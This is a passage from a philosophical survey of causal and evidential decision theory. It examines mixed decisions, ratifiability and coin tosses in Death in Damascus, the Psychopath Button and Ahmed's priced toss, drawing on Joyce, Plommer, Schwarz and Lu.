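Arntzenius also calls the resting point a mixed decision, but he denies that it involves a chance device. People hardly ever have a device in their heads that they can set to a chosen probability and then obey. If they did, they would face a different problem, with infinitely many pure options, one for each setting. He tentatively holds that making a mixed decision means having certain credences about one's acts at the end of rational deliberation. He admits this is odd, because it makes decision theory a theory of what agents should believe about their acts rather than of which acts are rational.

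He accepts the oddity in order to avoid regret. His guiding principle, which he names after Edith Piaf, is that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He supports a related principle with a comparison. If a friend who shares your values and starting beliefs learns something new and may tell you only what to do, you should take the advice. Your later self, who will know more than you do now, is in the same position.

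Egan's Psychopath Button, which kills all psychopaths, breaks Piaf's maxim. Johnny values death at 0, survival at 100, and survival in a world without psychopaths at 110. He thinks he has a 1 per cent chance of being a psychopath, so pressing the button is worth 108.9 to him and not pressing is worth 100. But he also thinks that 90 per cent of those who press are psychopaths, so once he has decided to press, pressing is worth only 11. If he decides not to press, he becomes sure that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing is worth 110. He regrets either decision as soon as he has made it.

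The options tie when Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, which means a credence of 10/99 that he will press. He then has no reason to revise either credence. (Arntzenius gives 9/110 and 10/110, at which pressing would still be slightly better.) If a problem has several equilibria, Arntzenius requires the one with the highest utility. So in Skyrms's shell game, an agent who starts out almost certain of taking the shell with ten cents can't excuse itself by saying that its deliberation got stuck there.

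Arntzenius's theory leaves open what finally moves Johnny's hand. He can allow for a predictor who responds to the agent's final credences instead of its acts, provided that small changes in the credences change the response only slightly. A predictor like the one in Halpern's example, who treats a probability of 0.999 quite differently from certainty, would violate this condition, and Arntzenius thinks that continuous laws of physics rule such predictors out. But a predictor who foresees the tie-break responds to the act itself. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that Arntzenius then gives the mixed decision the wrong value. Even without such a predictor, Johnny will either press or not press, and whichever he does will be news to him. The maxim protects him from regretting his credences, but he has more reason to care about regretting his act.

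### Joyce on belief and picking

Joyce reaches the same resting point without any principle about regret, by examining Johnny's starting credences. Johnny gives himself a 1 per cent chance of being a psychopath. Since he thinks that only pressers are psychopaths, and that 90 per cent of pressers are, he must give himself about a 1.1 per cent chance of pressing. Yet he ranks pressing above not pressing. If he believes that he is free to do what he likes and that he does what he ranks highest, he can't also be almost certain that he won't press.

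He must therefore become more confident that he will press. This makes him more confident that he is a psychopath and lowers the value of pressing. If he becomes too confident that he will press, not pressing ranks higher, and by the same argument he must become less confident. His beliefs about himself are consistent only when the options tie, because then he can be sure of maximising expected utility whatever he does. Plommer tentatively accepts this argument.

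Joyce also agrees with Armendt that a choice should not ignore available evidence, and calls this requirement Full Information. He compares an agent who acts on its first ranking to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at her face-down card.

The argument doesn't apply to someone who knows that he is weak-willed, because he can consistently expect to take the option he ranks lower. Joyce also acknowledges that some decision theorists, including Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, deny that agents should have credences about a choice they are still making. If they are right, leanings can't serve as evidence and the process never starts.

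Joyce thinks that once the man in Damascus gives probability 0.5 to staying, he can rationally stay, leave or toss a coin of any bias, because all of these have the same causal expected utility. Being ratifiable doesn't make the 50:50 mixture a better choice than the others. The man has to pick, which for Joyce means selecting among equally good options by a process that doesn't reflect any reason for preferring one of them.

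Joyce accepts that the man will regret his pick, but denies that this makes the pick irrational. Suppose that Death is right nine times in ten. If the man learns that he is staying, he will value staying at 10, and if he learns that he is leaving, he will value staying at 90. At equilibrium he thinks he is equally likely to stay or leave, so his expected later value for staying is 50, the same as its value to him now. His present valuation already allows for the regret. He also can't follow the advice of his better-informed later self, who will recommend whichever city he hasn't chosen. This seems a good reply for anyone who already accepts causal decision theory. An evidential theorist will object that the man is ignoring how often people who pick as he does end up dead.

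On Joyce's unusual interpretation, the agent's credences are predictions during deliberation, but at equilibrium they measure the relative strength of her motives. He takes the idea from Robert Aumann's account of mixed strategies in games, in which the probabilities in one player's strategy are the other player's beliefs about what that player will do. By Joyce's preferred method, the assassin ends up leaning 60 to 40 towards refraining, but she may still shoot without being irrational. She should think that people with her motives shoot 40 per cent of the time, but she needn't think that her own probability of shooting is 40 per cent.

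Her pick still has a cause, and it may be correlated with the lesion. Joyce says that if the lesion makes people pick shooting more often, she will regret whatever she does, and this only shows that foreseen regret can't make an act irrational. If the lesion and the way people pick are merely correlated, perhaps because of a common cause, he thinks a causal theorist should ignore what the pick indicates. Death's appointment book seems to be the second kind of case, since the entry doesn't cause the man to pick a city.

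Joyce's view therefore allows the man to pick Damascus even if Death is a perfect predictor and has foreseen how he would pick. His indecision is not an equilibrium by Schwarz's test, because each city is worth more than remaining undecided, but it is one by Joyce's, because the cities tie and he will get no further evidence about Death until he has picked. Yet he is certain to die in whichever city he picks, whereas a coin toss that Death couldn't foresee would give him an even chance of living.

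## What is a mixed act worth if the predictor foresees its result?

A coin toss gives the man an even chance of living only if Death can't foresee how the coin will land. Harper assumed that Death can't. Plommer drops this assumption and argues that the usual method, which values a mixed act as the weighted average of its pure options, then gives the wrong answer. If Death foresees every toss, this method still puts the man's chance of living at one half, although he is certain to die.

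### Two fair bets and a certain loss

Plommer begins with bets that involve no predictor, where the value of a mixed act is often the average of the values of its options. Suppose a gambler thinks that Bill has a 70 per cent chance of beating Ted in a boxing match. If he stakes $10, a correct bet on Bill brings a profit of $2 and a correct bet on Ted a profit of $30. A bet on Bill is therefore worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −$1.60, and a bet on Ted is worth 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 10 = $2. If he tosses a fair coin to decide which bet to make, the mixed act is worth the average of the two, $0.20. Calculating its value from every combination of coin toss and winner gives the same figure, because the toss is independent of the fight.

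In Plommer's Pet Bet, someone is adopting two brothers, Tom and Tim, from an animal shelter. The staff toss a fair coin to decide whether to send cats or dogs. A friend proposes a $100 bet on Tim's species and suggests that the adopter must bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog.

The adopter is certain to lose $100, because Tom's species determines which bet the adopter must make, and his brother Tim belongs to the same species. If Tom is a cat, for example, the adopter has to bet that Tim is a dog, and loses. The friend can claim that the arrangement is fair because Tim is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, which makes each bet worth zero on its own and the average zero too. But the calculation should use the value of each bet given that Tom's species selects it, which is −$100.

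Plommer compares taking a pure option to betting on a state. A mixed act is then like letting a chance device select the bet. Averaging the values of the bets gives the right value for the mixed act if the device is independent of the state, as a coin toss is independent of a boxing match, but it can fail if the device and the state are correlated.

### Foreseeing the mixture and foreseeing the outcome

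Harper's Death is a mixture-predictor, or type 2 in Plommer's terms. An outcome-predictor, Plommer's type 1, foresees which pure option a mixed act will end in. Plommer compares the two in a game show where the contestant may open one of two closed boxes and keep what she finds. The host has put $100 in the box he predicted she wouldn't open, and she gets an extra $10 for opening box A.

| | $100 is in A | $100 is in B |
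|---|---|---|
| Open A | 110 | 10 |
| Open B | 0 | 100 |

As in Death in Damascus, neither pure option is ratifiable. The boxes have an equal expected value of $55 when her credence that the $100 is in A is 9/20.

Suppose now that she uses a chance device that picks box A with probability 11/20, and that the host is a mixture-predictor. He foresees her probabilities and puts the $100 in B with probability 11/20, using a chance device of his own. The contestant's credence that it is in A is then 9/20, so each box is worth $55. The two devices are independent, so her mixed act is also worth $55 and is ratifiable. (Plommer's host randomises only if he foresees exactly 11/20, and otherwise favours one box for certain. A host who always matched the contestant's probabilities would produce the same figures.)

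If the host is an outcome-predictor, the contestant's credence that the $100 is in A is still 9/20, because the money is there exactly when her device picks B. Opening either box outright is still worth $55. But her device always picks the box without the $100. She gets the extra $10 with probability 11/20 and otherwise gets nothing, so the mixed act is worth only $5.50. Once she has settled on it, she would rather open either box outright.

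Plommer also puts the point as a contradiction. If the usual average were correct, the contestant would have a 9/20 × 11/20 = 99/400 chance of opening B and finding the $100. (He misprints the figure as 101/400.) Yet she is certain that this won't happen, because the host has foreseen which box she will open. Any genuine mixture, whatever its probabilities, is worth less than opening either box outright. If she opens A with probability p, her mixed act is worth 10p, while opening A outright is worth 110 − 100p and opening B outright is worth 100p.

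The same is true of Death in Damascus. If Death always foresees where the man will end up, the 50:50 mixture is worth 0 instead of 50. If Death is right nine times in ten about the man's destination, however he selects it, the mixture is worth 10.

| Problem and mixture | Each pure option, once the agent has settled on the mixture | Mixture, against a mixture-predictor | Mixture, against an outcome-predictor |
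|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, opening A with probability 11/20 | 55 | 55 | 5.5 |
| Damascus, 50:50, Death never errs | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Damascus, 50:50, Death is right nine times in ten | 50 | 50 | 10 |

Against a Death who never errs, a man who supposes that he will stay values staying at 0, and a man who supposes that he will leave values leaving at 0. The low figures in the last column are therefore not a special penalty for tossing a coin. Tossing a coin was supposed to improve on these values, but it doesn't against an outcome-predictor.

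### Putting the coin into the states

The mistake is to use states that leave out the coin. The causal formula doesn't need to change. In Joyce's version of the formula, each state must be a maximally complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what the agent does. "Death is in Damascus" meets this standard if the man can only stay or leave. Once he can also toss a coin, that state is incomplete, because it doesn't settle whether he would live if he tossed.

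The states therefore have to include how the coin would land as well as Death's location, since the man has no influence over either. The following table gives the values of his three acts in the four resulting states. The last two rows give his credences if he supposes that he will toss a fair coin.

| | Death in Damascus, coin would pick Damascus | Death in Damascus, coin would pick Aleppo | Death in Aleppo, coin would pick Damascus | Death in Aleppo, coin would pick Aleppo |
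|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Leave | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Credence, mixture-predictor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Credence, perfect outcome-predictor | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Staying and leaving are each worth 50 with either set of credences. Tossing is worth 50 with the first set and 0 with the second. If Death foresees the coin's result nine times in ten, the credences are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, and tossing is worth 10.

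Some philosophers deny that there is any fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, so they may not accept these states. Plommer shows that they get the same result with David Lewis's version of the causal formula, in which an act's value in a state depends on the outcomes to expect given both the act and the state. Suppose the man is sure he will toss. Since Death never errs, given that Death is in Damascus, the coin will send the man there and he will die. The same holds for Aleppo, so tossing is worth 0 in both states.

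One of Halpern's two conditions for a ratifiable mixture therefore fails. It requires a mixture to produce the outcomes of its pure options with the stated probabilities, and this must hold within each state. When Death is in Damascus, a fair coin would have to give the man an even chance of going to Aleppo, but against a perfect outcome-predictor it gives him no chance. The other condition, about evidence, holds because the man's credence about Death's location is still the weighted average of what it would be if he stayed and if he left.

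### Why no mixture is ratifiable

Plommer proves a general result for problems with two pure options, A1 and A2, neither of which is ratifiable. Let M be the mixed act that takes A1 with probability p and A2 otherwise. He assumes that the predictor is an outcome-predictor, which means that a pure option is equally good evidence about the state whether the agent takes it outright or as a result of M.

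As before, U_A(B) is the value of B on the supposition that the agent chooses A. The value of the mixture on the supposition that the agent chooses it is

U_M(M) = p × U_A1(A1) + (1 − p) × U_A2(A2)

So the mixture is worth a weighted average of the pure options' values after all, provided each option is valued given that the agent takes it. Each side of the Pet Bet should likewise have been valued given that Tom's species selected it.

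Suppose the agent has settled on M and considers taking A1 outright instead. With probability p, the predictor foresaw A1. With probability 1 − p, he foresaw A2, and taking A1 would prove him wrong. The value of A1 is therefore

U_M(A1) = p × U_A1(A1) + (1 − p) × U_A2(A1)

The two formulas differ only in their last terms, so subtracting one from the other gives

U_M(M) − U_M(A1) = (1 − p) × [U_A2(A2) − U_A2(A1)]

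The bracketed term is negative because A2 is not ratifiable, so an agent who supposes that it will take A2 rates A1 higher. A1 is therefore worth more than the mixture whenever p is below 1. The same argument with the options reversed shows that A2 is worth more than the mixture whenever p is above 0. In the Damascus case, if Death predicts correctly nine times in ten, the bracketed term is 10 − 90 = −80. At p = 0.5, the mixture is therefore worth 40 less than going to either city.

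Whether the contestant can do better by switching to a different mixture depends on how her device responds when she changes its setting. Suppose the device is a pointer that stops at a random place on a scale from 0 to 1, and she opens A if it stops below her chosen setting. She has chosen 0.55, and the host has foreseen where the pointer will stop. Moving the setting to 0.65 changes her choice only if the pointer stops between 0.55 and 0.65, in which case she opens A instead of B and finds the $100 there. The new setting is worth 10 × 0.65 + 100 × 0.10 = $16.50, compared with $5.50 for the old one.

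In general, if she has settled on p, a mixture with probability q is worth 10q + 100 × |p − q|. This is always highest at q = 0 or q = 1, so the best alternative is a pure option. Plommer rejects two other answers. The first is that any change of setting, however small, would destroy the correlation between the prediction and what she does. A tiny change would then raise the value from $5.50 to $55, which he finds implausible. The second is that the host would still be right about her whatever setting she switched to. But the host has already placed the money, so if a new setting changes which box she opens, it must also make his prediction wrong.

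If Death is an outcome-predictor, Harper's main example is one of the cases he himself set aside as pathological. Plommer concludes instead that ratifiability can't be a requirement of rational choice, since agents can't have a duty to do something impossible. He tentatively follows Joyce in letting the man choose either city once his credences make the two cities tie. But he thinks Joyce is wrong to also allow a coin toss, because the toss is worth less than choosing a city.

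This correction seems right if the man already expects to toss. If he expects to go to one of the cities without tossing, Death's entry is a forecast of that choice, and the result of a coin toss he doesn't expect to make may be no evidence about that entry. Tossing would then be worth 50 to him, as Joyce says. Plommer also admits that his view doesn't explain how an agent can carry out a pure decision, since beginning to act on it is evidence that the other option is better.

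### The Psychopath Button

Egan's Psychopath Button is harder to classify because nobody in it makes predictions. In Plommer's version, Paul values the outcomes as Johnny did (0 for death, 100 for survival and 110 for survival without psychopaths) but starts with different credences. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he doesn't.

Paul starts with a credence of 0.05 that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 104.5 to him, and according to causal decision theory he should press. Egan considers this a counterexample to the theory. Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases add nothing to the argument against causal decision theory, and that they don't refute it unless Newcomb's problem already has.

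Arntzenius and Wallace (2010, *Diachronic Rationality and Prediction-Based Games*) both use mixed decisions to deal with the button. If Paul presses with probability 1/22, his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/22 × 0.95 + 21/22 × 0.05 = 1/11. Pressing outright is then worth 10/11 × 110 = 100, the same as not pressing. The mixture, valued as usual by averaging the two, is also worth 100 and is ratifiable.

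Plommer instead works out how likely each outcome is for someone who carries out the mixture.

| Outcome of the mixture | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Paul doesn't press | 420/440 | 100 |
| He presses and is a psychopath | 19/440 | 0 |
| He presses and is not a psychopath | 1/440 | 110 |

The mixture is therefore worth about 95.7, or about −4.3 on Plommer's scale, which sets survival among psychopaths at 0. If Paul presses as a result of the mixture, he is 19 times as likely to be a psychopath as not. The gamble would be worth taking only if harmless presses were ten times as common as fatal ones. Once Paul has settled on the mixture, he would prefer either to press outright or not to press at all.

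An obvious objection is that this treats the result of a die roll as evidence about Paul's mental health. A predictor might conceivably foresee how a die will land, but it is hard to see why a die should land differently for psychopaths. The condition of Paul's brain was fixed before he rolled. His willingness to roll may be evidence about him, but the number that comes up should add no more. On this view, his mixed act is worth the usual average, as it would be against a mixture-predictor.

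Plommer replies that the case may become incoherent if Paul's device is independent of his mental health. If Paul is sure that he will use such a device, then pressing and not pressing must be equally good evidence about whether he is a psychopath. But the case stipulates that his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he doesn't.

This doesn't seem to answer the objection. Paul can think that people who press usually do so because they are psychopaths, but that a press caused by a die is no evidence of psychopathy. His credence that he is a psychopath, given that he presses, would be 0.95 before he settles on a way of choosing and 1/11 once he has settled on the die. These credences contradict each other only if the 0.95 has to apply to every press, whatever causes it.

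In his second reply, Plommer stipulates that pressing is evidence of psychopathy however it comes about. He points out that Wallace describes the case in the same way, and quotes him as writing that Paul's opinion about himself depends "only on the end result: what button he presses". Given that stipulation, the usual average gives the wrong value, and Wallace's use of a mixed decision here fails. Plommer doesn't object to the rest of Wallace's paper, which deals with mixture-predictors. But the stipulation makes the story stranger, because a device that satisfies it can't be an ordinary die.

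### Which kind of predictor is Death?

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) defines a mixed act as a probability distribution over pure options whose probabilities are independent of the pure options' possible outcomes. Under this definition, the usual average is always correct for a mixed act. But the definition doesn't ensure that the man in Damascus has a mixed act to choose. If Death can foresee how the man's coin will land, tossing it is not a mixed act in this sense, and it is still worth 0.

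Meacham himself calls independence a substantial assumption to make about such an astounding predictor. The assumption greatly improves the man's chances, so Meacham concludes that the version with mixed acts is a different decision problem, and that solving it doesn't excuse counterintuitive results in the original. He compares mixed acts to omniscience, which would be useful to have, though a decision theory still has to deal with agents who lack it.

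Plommer thinks Death must be an outcome-predictor, because the point of the story is that nobody can cheat death. If Death could foresee only the probabilities, anyone could get an even chance of escape by tossing a coin. The wording of Gibbard and Harper's version partly supports him, because Death's forecast is about where the man will be, however he gets there. In the passage that Meacham quotes, the appointment book lists a time and a place, and a person dies if and only if it "correctly states in what city he will be".

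But Plommer describes the forecasts as infallible, while Gibbard and Harper call them only "highly reliable". Death could have earned that description by predicting people who made up their minds without tossing a coin. We could then infer little from his record about how well he predicts coin tosses, so Harper's assumption could still hold. Wallace also recommends randomising against a Death who is a very good predictor, but he is less sure that his analysis applies if Death is capable of "actual prophecy". Plommer suspects that this remark is about outcome-predictors.

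Death could in principle foresee every toss without prophecy if facts he could learn weeks earlier settle how the coin will land. He would work out the result from those facts, as he does with the man's own decisions. If nothing in the past settles it, he would need something like a crystal ball, which Plommer excludes from his examples. Gibbard and Harper's story doesn't specify which case applies, because the man in it has no coin, so anyone who gives him one also has to specify how well Death can foresee the toss.

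The mixture is ratifiable, and Harper's solution works, only if Death predicts the coin no better than chance. If Death correctly foresees a fair coin with probability r, tossing it is worth 100 × (1 − r), while each city is worth 50 to a man who has settled on tossing. If Death is right 51 times in 100, the toss is worth 49, one point less than either city. As Death gets better at predicting the coin, the man's chance of living, and so the fair price of a bet on his survival, falls gradually from one half to zero.

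## Would a causal agent prefer a coin toss, or pay for one?

If Death can't foresee the coin at all, as Harper's solution requires, the 50:50 mixture is ratifiable, so a man who has settled on it has no reason to change his mind. But the causal rule never gives him a reason to settle on it in the first place, because a free toss is at best as good as going straight to one of the cities, and a toss that costs money is worse.

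### Why randomising never comes out ahead

Let M be the mixed act that takes option A with probability m and option B otherwise. If the chance device is independent of the state, the value of M in each state is the weighted average of the values of A and B there. Putting this into the causal formula gives

U(M) = Σ P(K) × [m × u(A, K) + (1 − m) × u(B, K)] = m × U(A) + (1 − m) × U(B)

An average of two numbers can't be higher than the larger of them, so M is never worth more than the better of A and B. If A and B differ in value, any genuine mixture is worth less than the better one. For example, a man with credence 0.6 that Death is in Damascus values staying at 40, leaving at 60 and a fair toss at 50.

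A device that wasn't independent of the state could do better. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, imagines an air traveller who can't decide whether to risk a short layover. She would like a coin that landed heads, for the short layover, only when her first flight was going to be on time, but no real coin could do this.

When A and B tie, every mixture of them ties too. If the man gives each city a credence of 0.5, then staying, leaving and tossing a coin of any bias are all worth 50. Zollman concludes that someone who maximises expected utility may randomise only when indifferent, and is never required to. Adding mixtures doesn't break the tie, because it gives the man infinitely many equally good options instead of two. Choosing a mixture also means choosing to know less about one's own future action than one could, and under the standard theory that is never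 worth paying for.

Causal expected utility therefore can't single out the 50:50 mixture, so Harper's theory uses the ratifiability test to do it. A man who has settled on 50:50 thinks that a 60:40 mixture in favor of staying would be just as good. He would object to the 60:40 mixture only on the supposition that he had chosen it, because he would then rather leave. Harper thinks this is enough to rule the mixture out, but Joyce, who lets the man pick either city or toss a coin of any bias, disagrees.

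### What could justify the extra rule?

Game theorists face the same question about their own equilibria. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium strategy is to show heads half the time, but a player would do equally well with any other strategy against an opponent who does the same. Gibbard (1992), replying to a paper by Edward McClennen in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, calls such a strategy uniquely but weakly self-ratifying. It is the only one a player can adopt without coming to prefer another, but she finds the others just as good.

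According to Gibbard, McClennen accepted the standard solution for zero-sum games but denied that expected utility could support it. He thought dealing with a rational opponent calls for a different kind of reasoning from dealing with nature. If he were right, the man in Damascus might have a reason to randomise simply because Death is an adversary.

Gibbard replies that the puzzle can arise without any opponent. He imagines a gene that makes smoking cause cancer and makes people reckless enough to smoke even when they know the danger. To put figures on his example, let smoking without cancer be worth 100, refraining 90 and cancer 0. Suppose that smokers with the gene always get cancer, and that the chance that someone has the gene equals the probability with which she decides to smoke. Smoking with probability 0.1 is then the only self-ratifying choice. Given that choice, smoking and refraining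 are both worth 90, as is every mixture of the two. Gibbard concludes that the trouble comes from choices that are evidence about something they can't affect, whether or not that thing is a rational opponent.

McClennen also attacked the standard solution's assumption that a player expects her opponent to have foreseen whatever she finally decides. He argued that this assumption would equally support the absurd rule of judging each strategy by how well it would do if the opponent had foreseen it and made his best reply. In a game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, drivers who followed this rule would both drive straight on and crash.

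Gibbard agrees that the rule is absurd but denies that it follows. A driver can reasonably believe that if she is going to drive straight on, her opponent expects it, but not that if she were to drive straight on, he would have expected it. She hasn't yet worked out what it is rational to do. If the answer is to swerve, he expects her to swerve and would be wrong if she drove on. Gibbard compares her to someone who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and will be paid only if he marks the correct total on a multiple-choice test. He is good at arithmetic, so he can believe that if he is going to mark $130, the total is $130. But marking $130 because it is more than $125 would be wishful thinking.

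The absurd rule is tempting in Damascus because it would give the man a positive reason to toss a coin. If Death foresees mixtures and makes his best reply, staying and leaving each score 0 and the 50:50 mixture scores 50. An evidential theorist gets the same figures by asking what the man should expect on learning that he has made each choice. A causal theorist can't defend Harper's rule this way, because the man's choice doesn't affect what Death foresaw.

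Gibbard suggests that some of these cases may have no ideally rational choice, though he doesn't claim to have solved the puzzle. His example is two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian jumping game in which one player tries to land on the same foot as the other, and the other tries to land on a different foot. Each robot can read the other's program, and neither can randomise. They can't both predict each other in time, because then both would have to win. A more powerful program could predict them both, so perhaps for every reasoner there could be a better one.

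For games, Gibbard instead prefers the answer that rationality may permit more than one choice. Suppose Dick and Jane play a zero-sum game and Jane may rationally choose either of two acts. Dick can know that she is rational and still not know which she will choose. The equilibrium then requires only that Dick have the right credences about Jane, and she needn't randomise. This removes the odd demand that she adopt one particular mixture. But it doesn't help with the smoking gene, since nobody's uncertainty about the smoker affects whether she has the gene. It doesn't help the man in Damascus much either, because Death is very good at predicting which city he will choose.

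According to Zollman, this reading of mixtures is now close to a consensus among theorists who study players' beliefs. He traces it partly to work on poker. In 1949 Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed that a player who should sometimes bluff doesn't need a chance device. She can bluff with some losing cards and not with others, and her opponent, who can't see her hand, won't be able to tell the difference. John Harsanyi later proved a more general result for games in which each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways the others can't observe. Each player can always choose the pure option that suits her best, and to the others she will seem to randomise in roughly the equilibrium proportions.

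Zollman applies this to Death in Damascus. The man gains from a coin only because Death can't predict how it will land. Going to Aleppo for certain would serve him just as well if Death couldn't foresee it.

The coin does have one advantage, since it guarantees the man an even chance of living wherever Death is. Zollman finds a similar appeal to safety among poker players. Annie Duke, a professional, found that a rival adapted to her play faster than she could adapt to his, so she switched to a strategy that limited how much he could exploit her, and won. But someone who maximises expected utility gives no extra weight to a guarantee, so the theory would also have to add a preference for guarantees.

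### Ahmed's price

So far the toss has been free, so the man could either accept or decline it. Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a fee. Death can foresee where the man will go if he makes up his own mind. For a small fee, d, a merchant will toss a coin to decide where the man goes. Death knows whether he will accept the offer but not how the coin will land. The toss is worth 50 − d wherever Death is, so its value doesn't depend on the man's credences.

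| Credence that Death is in Damascus | Stay | Leave | Buy the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 50 − d |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 − d |
| 0.1 | 90 | 10 | 50 − d |

The causal theorist never pays for the toss, because one of the cities is always worth at least 50. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* (2018) sets out Ahmed's proof. If the toss costs d, it beats staying only when the man's credence that Death is in Damascus is above 0.5 + d/100, but leaving is then worth more than 50 + d and so beats the toss. The evidential theorist expects 0 from either city if Death never errs, and so would pay any fee below 50. If Death is right only nine times in ten, the limit is 40.

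Ahmed thinks that buying the toss is the only rational choice and that causal decision theory is therefore false. Soares and Levinstein agree about the case. In their version, life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, so the causal theorist expects at least $500 without the coin and $499 with it, and keeps the dollar. They doubt that even committed defenders of the theory would do this. Their causal agent instead uses a mental coin with a bias that matches his credences. They argue that if he often faces such problems and expects to stay about half the time, he should stay about half the time, or his credences would be badly calibrated. But Death foresees how the mental coin lands, so the agent dies wherever he goes.

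This makes the figure of 50 look strange. The man is certain that he will die if he doesn't buy the toss, so 50 isn't his estimate of his chance of living. The causal rule uses his belief that there is an even chance that Death is in Aleppo, in which case staying would save him. It ignores his belief that if Death is in Aleppo, he will go there too.

Soares and Levinstein take the case as support for functional decision theory, which has an agent consider what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. They suppose that Death runs a copy of the man's procedure. If that procedure had led to staying, Death would be waiting in Damascus, so choosing either city outright means certain death, and the coin is worth buying. They don't rule out that another version of causal decision theory would also recommend buying it.

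In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer describes the dispute over counterexamples of this kind, including Ahmed's, as an impasse because most causal theorists distrust the intuitions behind them.

### What the fee does to ratifiability

Refusing the toss doesn't help the man choose a city. Neither city is ratifiable, because if he supposes that he will go to one, he expects Death to be there and would rather go to the other. The fee makes the toss unratifiable too. If he supposes that he will buy it, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in each city, so he would rather go straight to one and save the fee. Unless he has a free coin that Death can't foresee, he has no ratifiable act, even if the fee is only one cent.

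Halpern reports that Reed Richter had already made the general point in 1984, showing that there may be no ratifiable act when randomising involves a loss. By the averaging formula, a mixture without such a loss can at best tie with its best component, so any loss makes it worse than that component. The loss could be a merchant's fee, mental effort or a penalty set by someone who wants to discourage randomising. In each case, if no pure option is ratifiable, no mixture is either.

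A ratifiable mixture still exists if the camel ride to Aleppo costs 10 and the coin toss is free. A man who tosses a fair coin then has an expected cost of 5, the average of the costs of staying and leaving. Halpern's existence proof allows for costs that average out in this way, but not for an extra charge on randomising itself.

He gives a parallel from game theory that he and Rafael Pass published in 2015. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action one third of the time. If players must pay a fee to randomise, however small, the game has no equilibrium. Against any strategy, some pure action does at least as well as a mixture before the fee, and so does better after it. This means neither player would randomise in equilibrium, but if neither randomises, at least one of them would do better by switching to another action.

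Harper would say that causal decision theory makes no recommendation here. This partly weakens Ahmed's objection, since the theory doesn't recommend that the man go to either city to die. But it doesn't recommend the toss either, which Ahmed thinks is the only act it should recommend. It is also awkward that a theory which selects a free toss as the only acceptable act makes no recommendation when the toss costs a cent.

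### Four versions of the offer

Schwarz's reply, also called *Dicing with death*, begins with the man's indecision. If he stays undecided between the cities, something has to break the tie. Ahmed assumes Death can foresee this tie-breaking but not the merchant's coin, and Schwarz also considers the other combinations. On the present scale, if d is the fee and Death never errs about what he can foresee, the average results are as follows.

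| What Death can foresee | Causal theorist | Evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaking | Stays undecided: 50 | Buys the toss: 50 − d |
| The coin only | Stays undecided: 50 | Goes to a city: 0 |
| The tie-breaking only | Seems to stay undecided: 0 | Buys the toss: 50 − d |
| Both | Seems to stay undecided: 0 | Goes to a city: 0 |

Schwarz says that the first two versions are counterexamples to evidential decision theory rather than to causal decision theory, and that neither theory has an advantage in the last. Only Ahmed's own version seems to favour evidential decision theory.

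The scorecard is less helpful to causal theorists than it looks. Doing well in other cases doesn't answer a counterexample. The causal theorist also does better in the first two versions only because his tie-breaking works as a free coin toss that Death can't foresee. An evidential theorist who knew he had such a device, and could choose to use it, would use it too. It is also odd for causal theorists to appeal to average winnings, since they reject that standard in Newcomb's problem.

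Schwarz also denies that the theory really recommends indecision in Ahmed's version, since either city looks better than remaining undecided. To see that nothing else is stable, let the man's credences be s that he will stay, l that he will leave and c that he will buy the toss. These add up to 1. If he leaves or stays without the coin, Death will be there, so his present state is worth c × (50 − d). Death is in Aleppo if he foresaw leaving, and half the time if he foresaw the toss, so staying is worth 100 × (l + c/2). Comparing each city with his present state gives

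value of staying − value of present state = 100l + cd

value of leaving − value of present state = 100s + cd

At least one of these is above zero whatever his credences are. If he is sure that he will leave, staying is ahead by 100. If he is evenly split between the cities, both are ahead by 50, and if he is sure that he will buy the toss, both are ahead by d. Being sure of the toss would be a resting point if there were no fee, but with any fee there is none.

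Schwarz finds this result more intuitive than Ahmed's verdict. Suppose the fee for tossing the coin is the loss of both arms. The evidential theorist will still toss it, provided that an even chance of living without arms is better than certain death. But a man who is confident that he will toss the coin should think that Death's location was not based on a prediction of his city. He could keep his arms and go straight to Aleppo with the same even chance of surviving. Schwarz suspects that people favour the toss because they assume that some option must be rational and can see that going straight to either city is not.

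He also mentions that unstable states can still be ranked by value. The best state is being sure of the toss, which is worth 50 − d, while being sure of either city is worth 0. A causal theorist who added this ranking would buy the coin and would give up his arms for it as well. The ranking values each state by what the man can expect given that he is in it, which is close to how an evidential theorist values options. Defending the causal theory this way therefore seems to concede a lot to the evidential theory.

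### The goalkeeper with his eyes closed

Lu's paper, written as an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, is a fuller defence. Lu accepts Ahmed's proof but doubts the story makes sense. If the man can turn himself into a chance device, as Harper thinks, he doesn't need to buy a toss. He could also keep the penny the merchant wants and toss it himself. To exclude these replies, Ahmed has to suppose that Death can foresee every random process available to the man except the merchant's coin.

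Lu then asks how Death could foresee which city an undecided man will choose when the man can't. Death might extrapolate from the man's past behaviour, but nothing in an ordinary past resembles an appointment with Death. If the man had survived many such appointments, he would have no reason to think Death a good predictor. Death might also simulate the man's deliberation, but Lu argues that the simulation would only reach the same even split between the cities and stop there.

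This complaint is fair if the simulation copies only the man's reasoning, but not if it also copies whatever breaks the tie. If nerves or habit finally get him out of the house, a sufficiently detailed simulation would include them.

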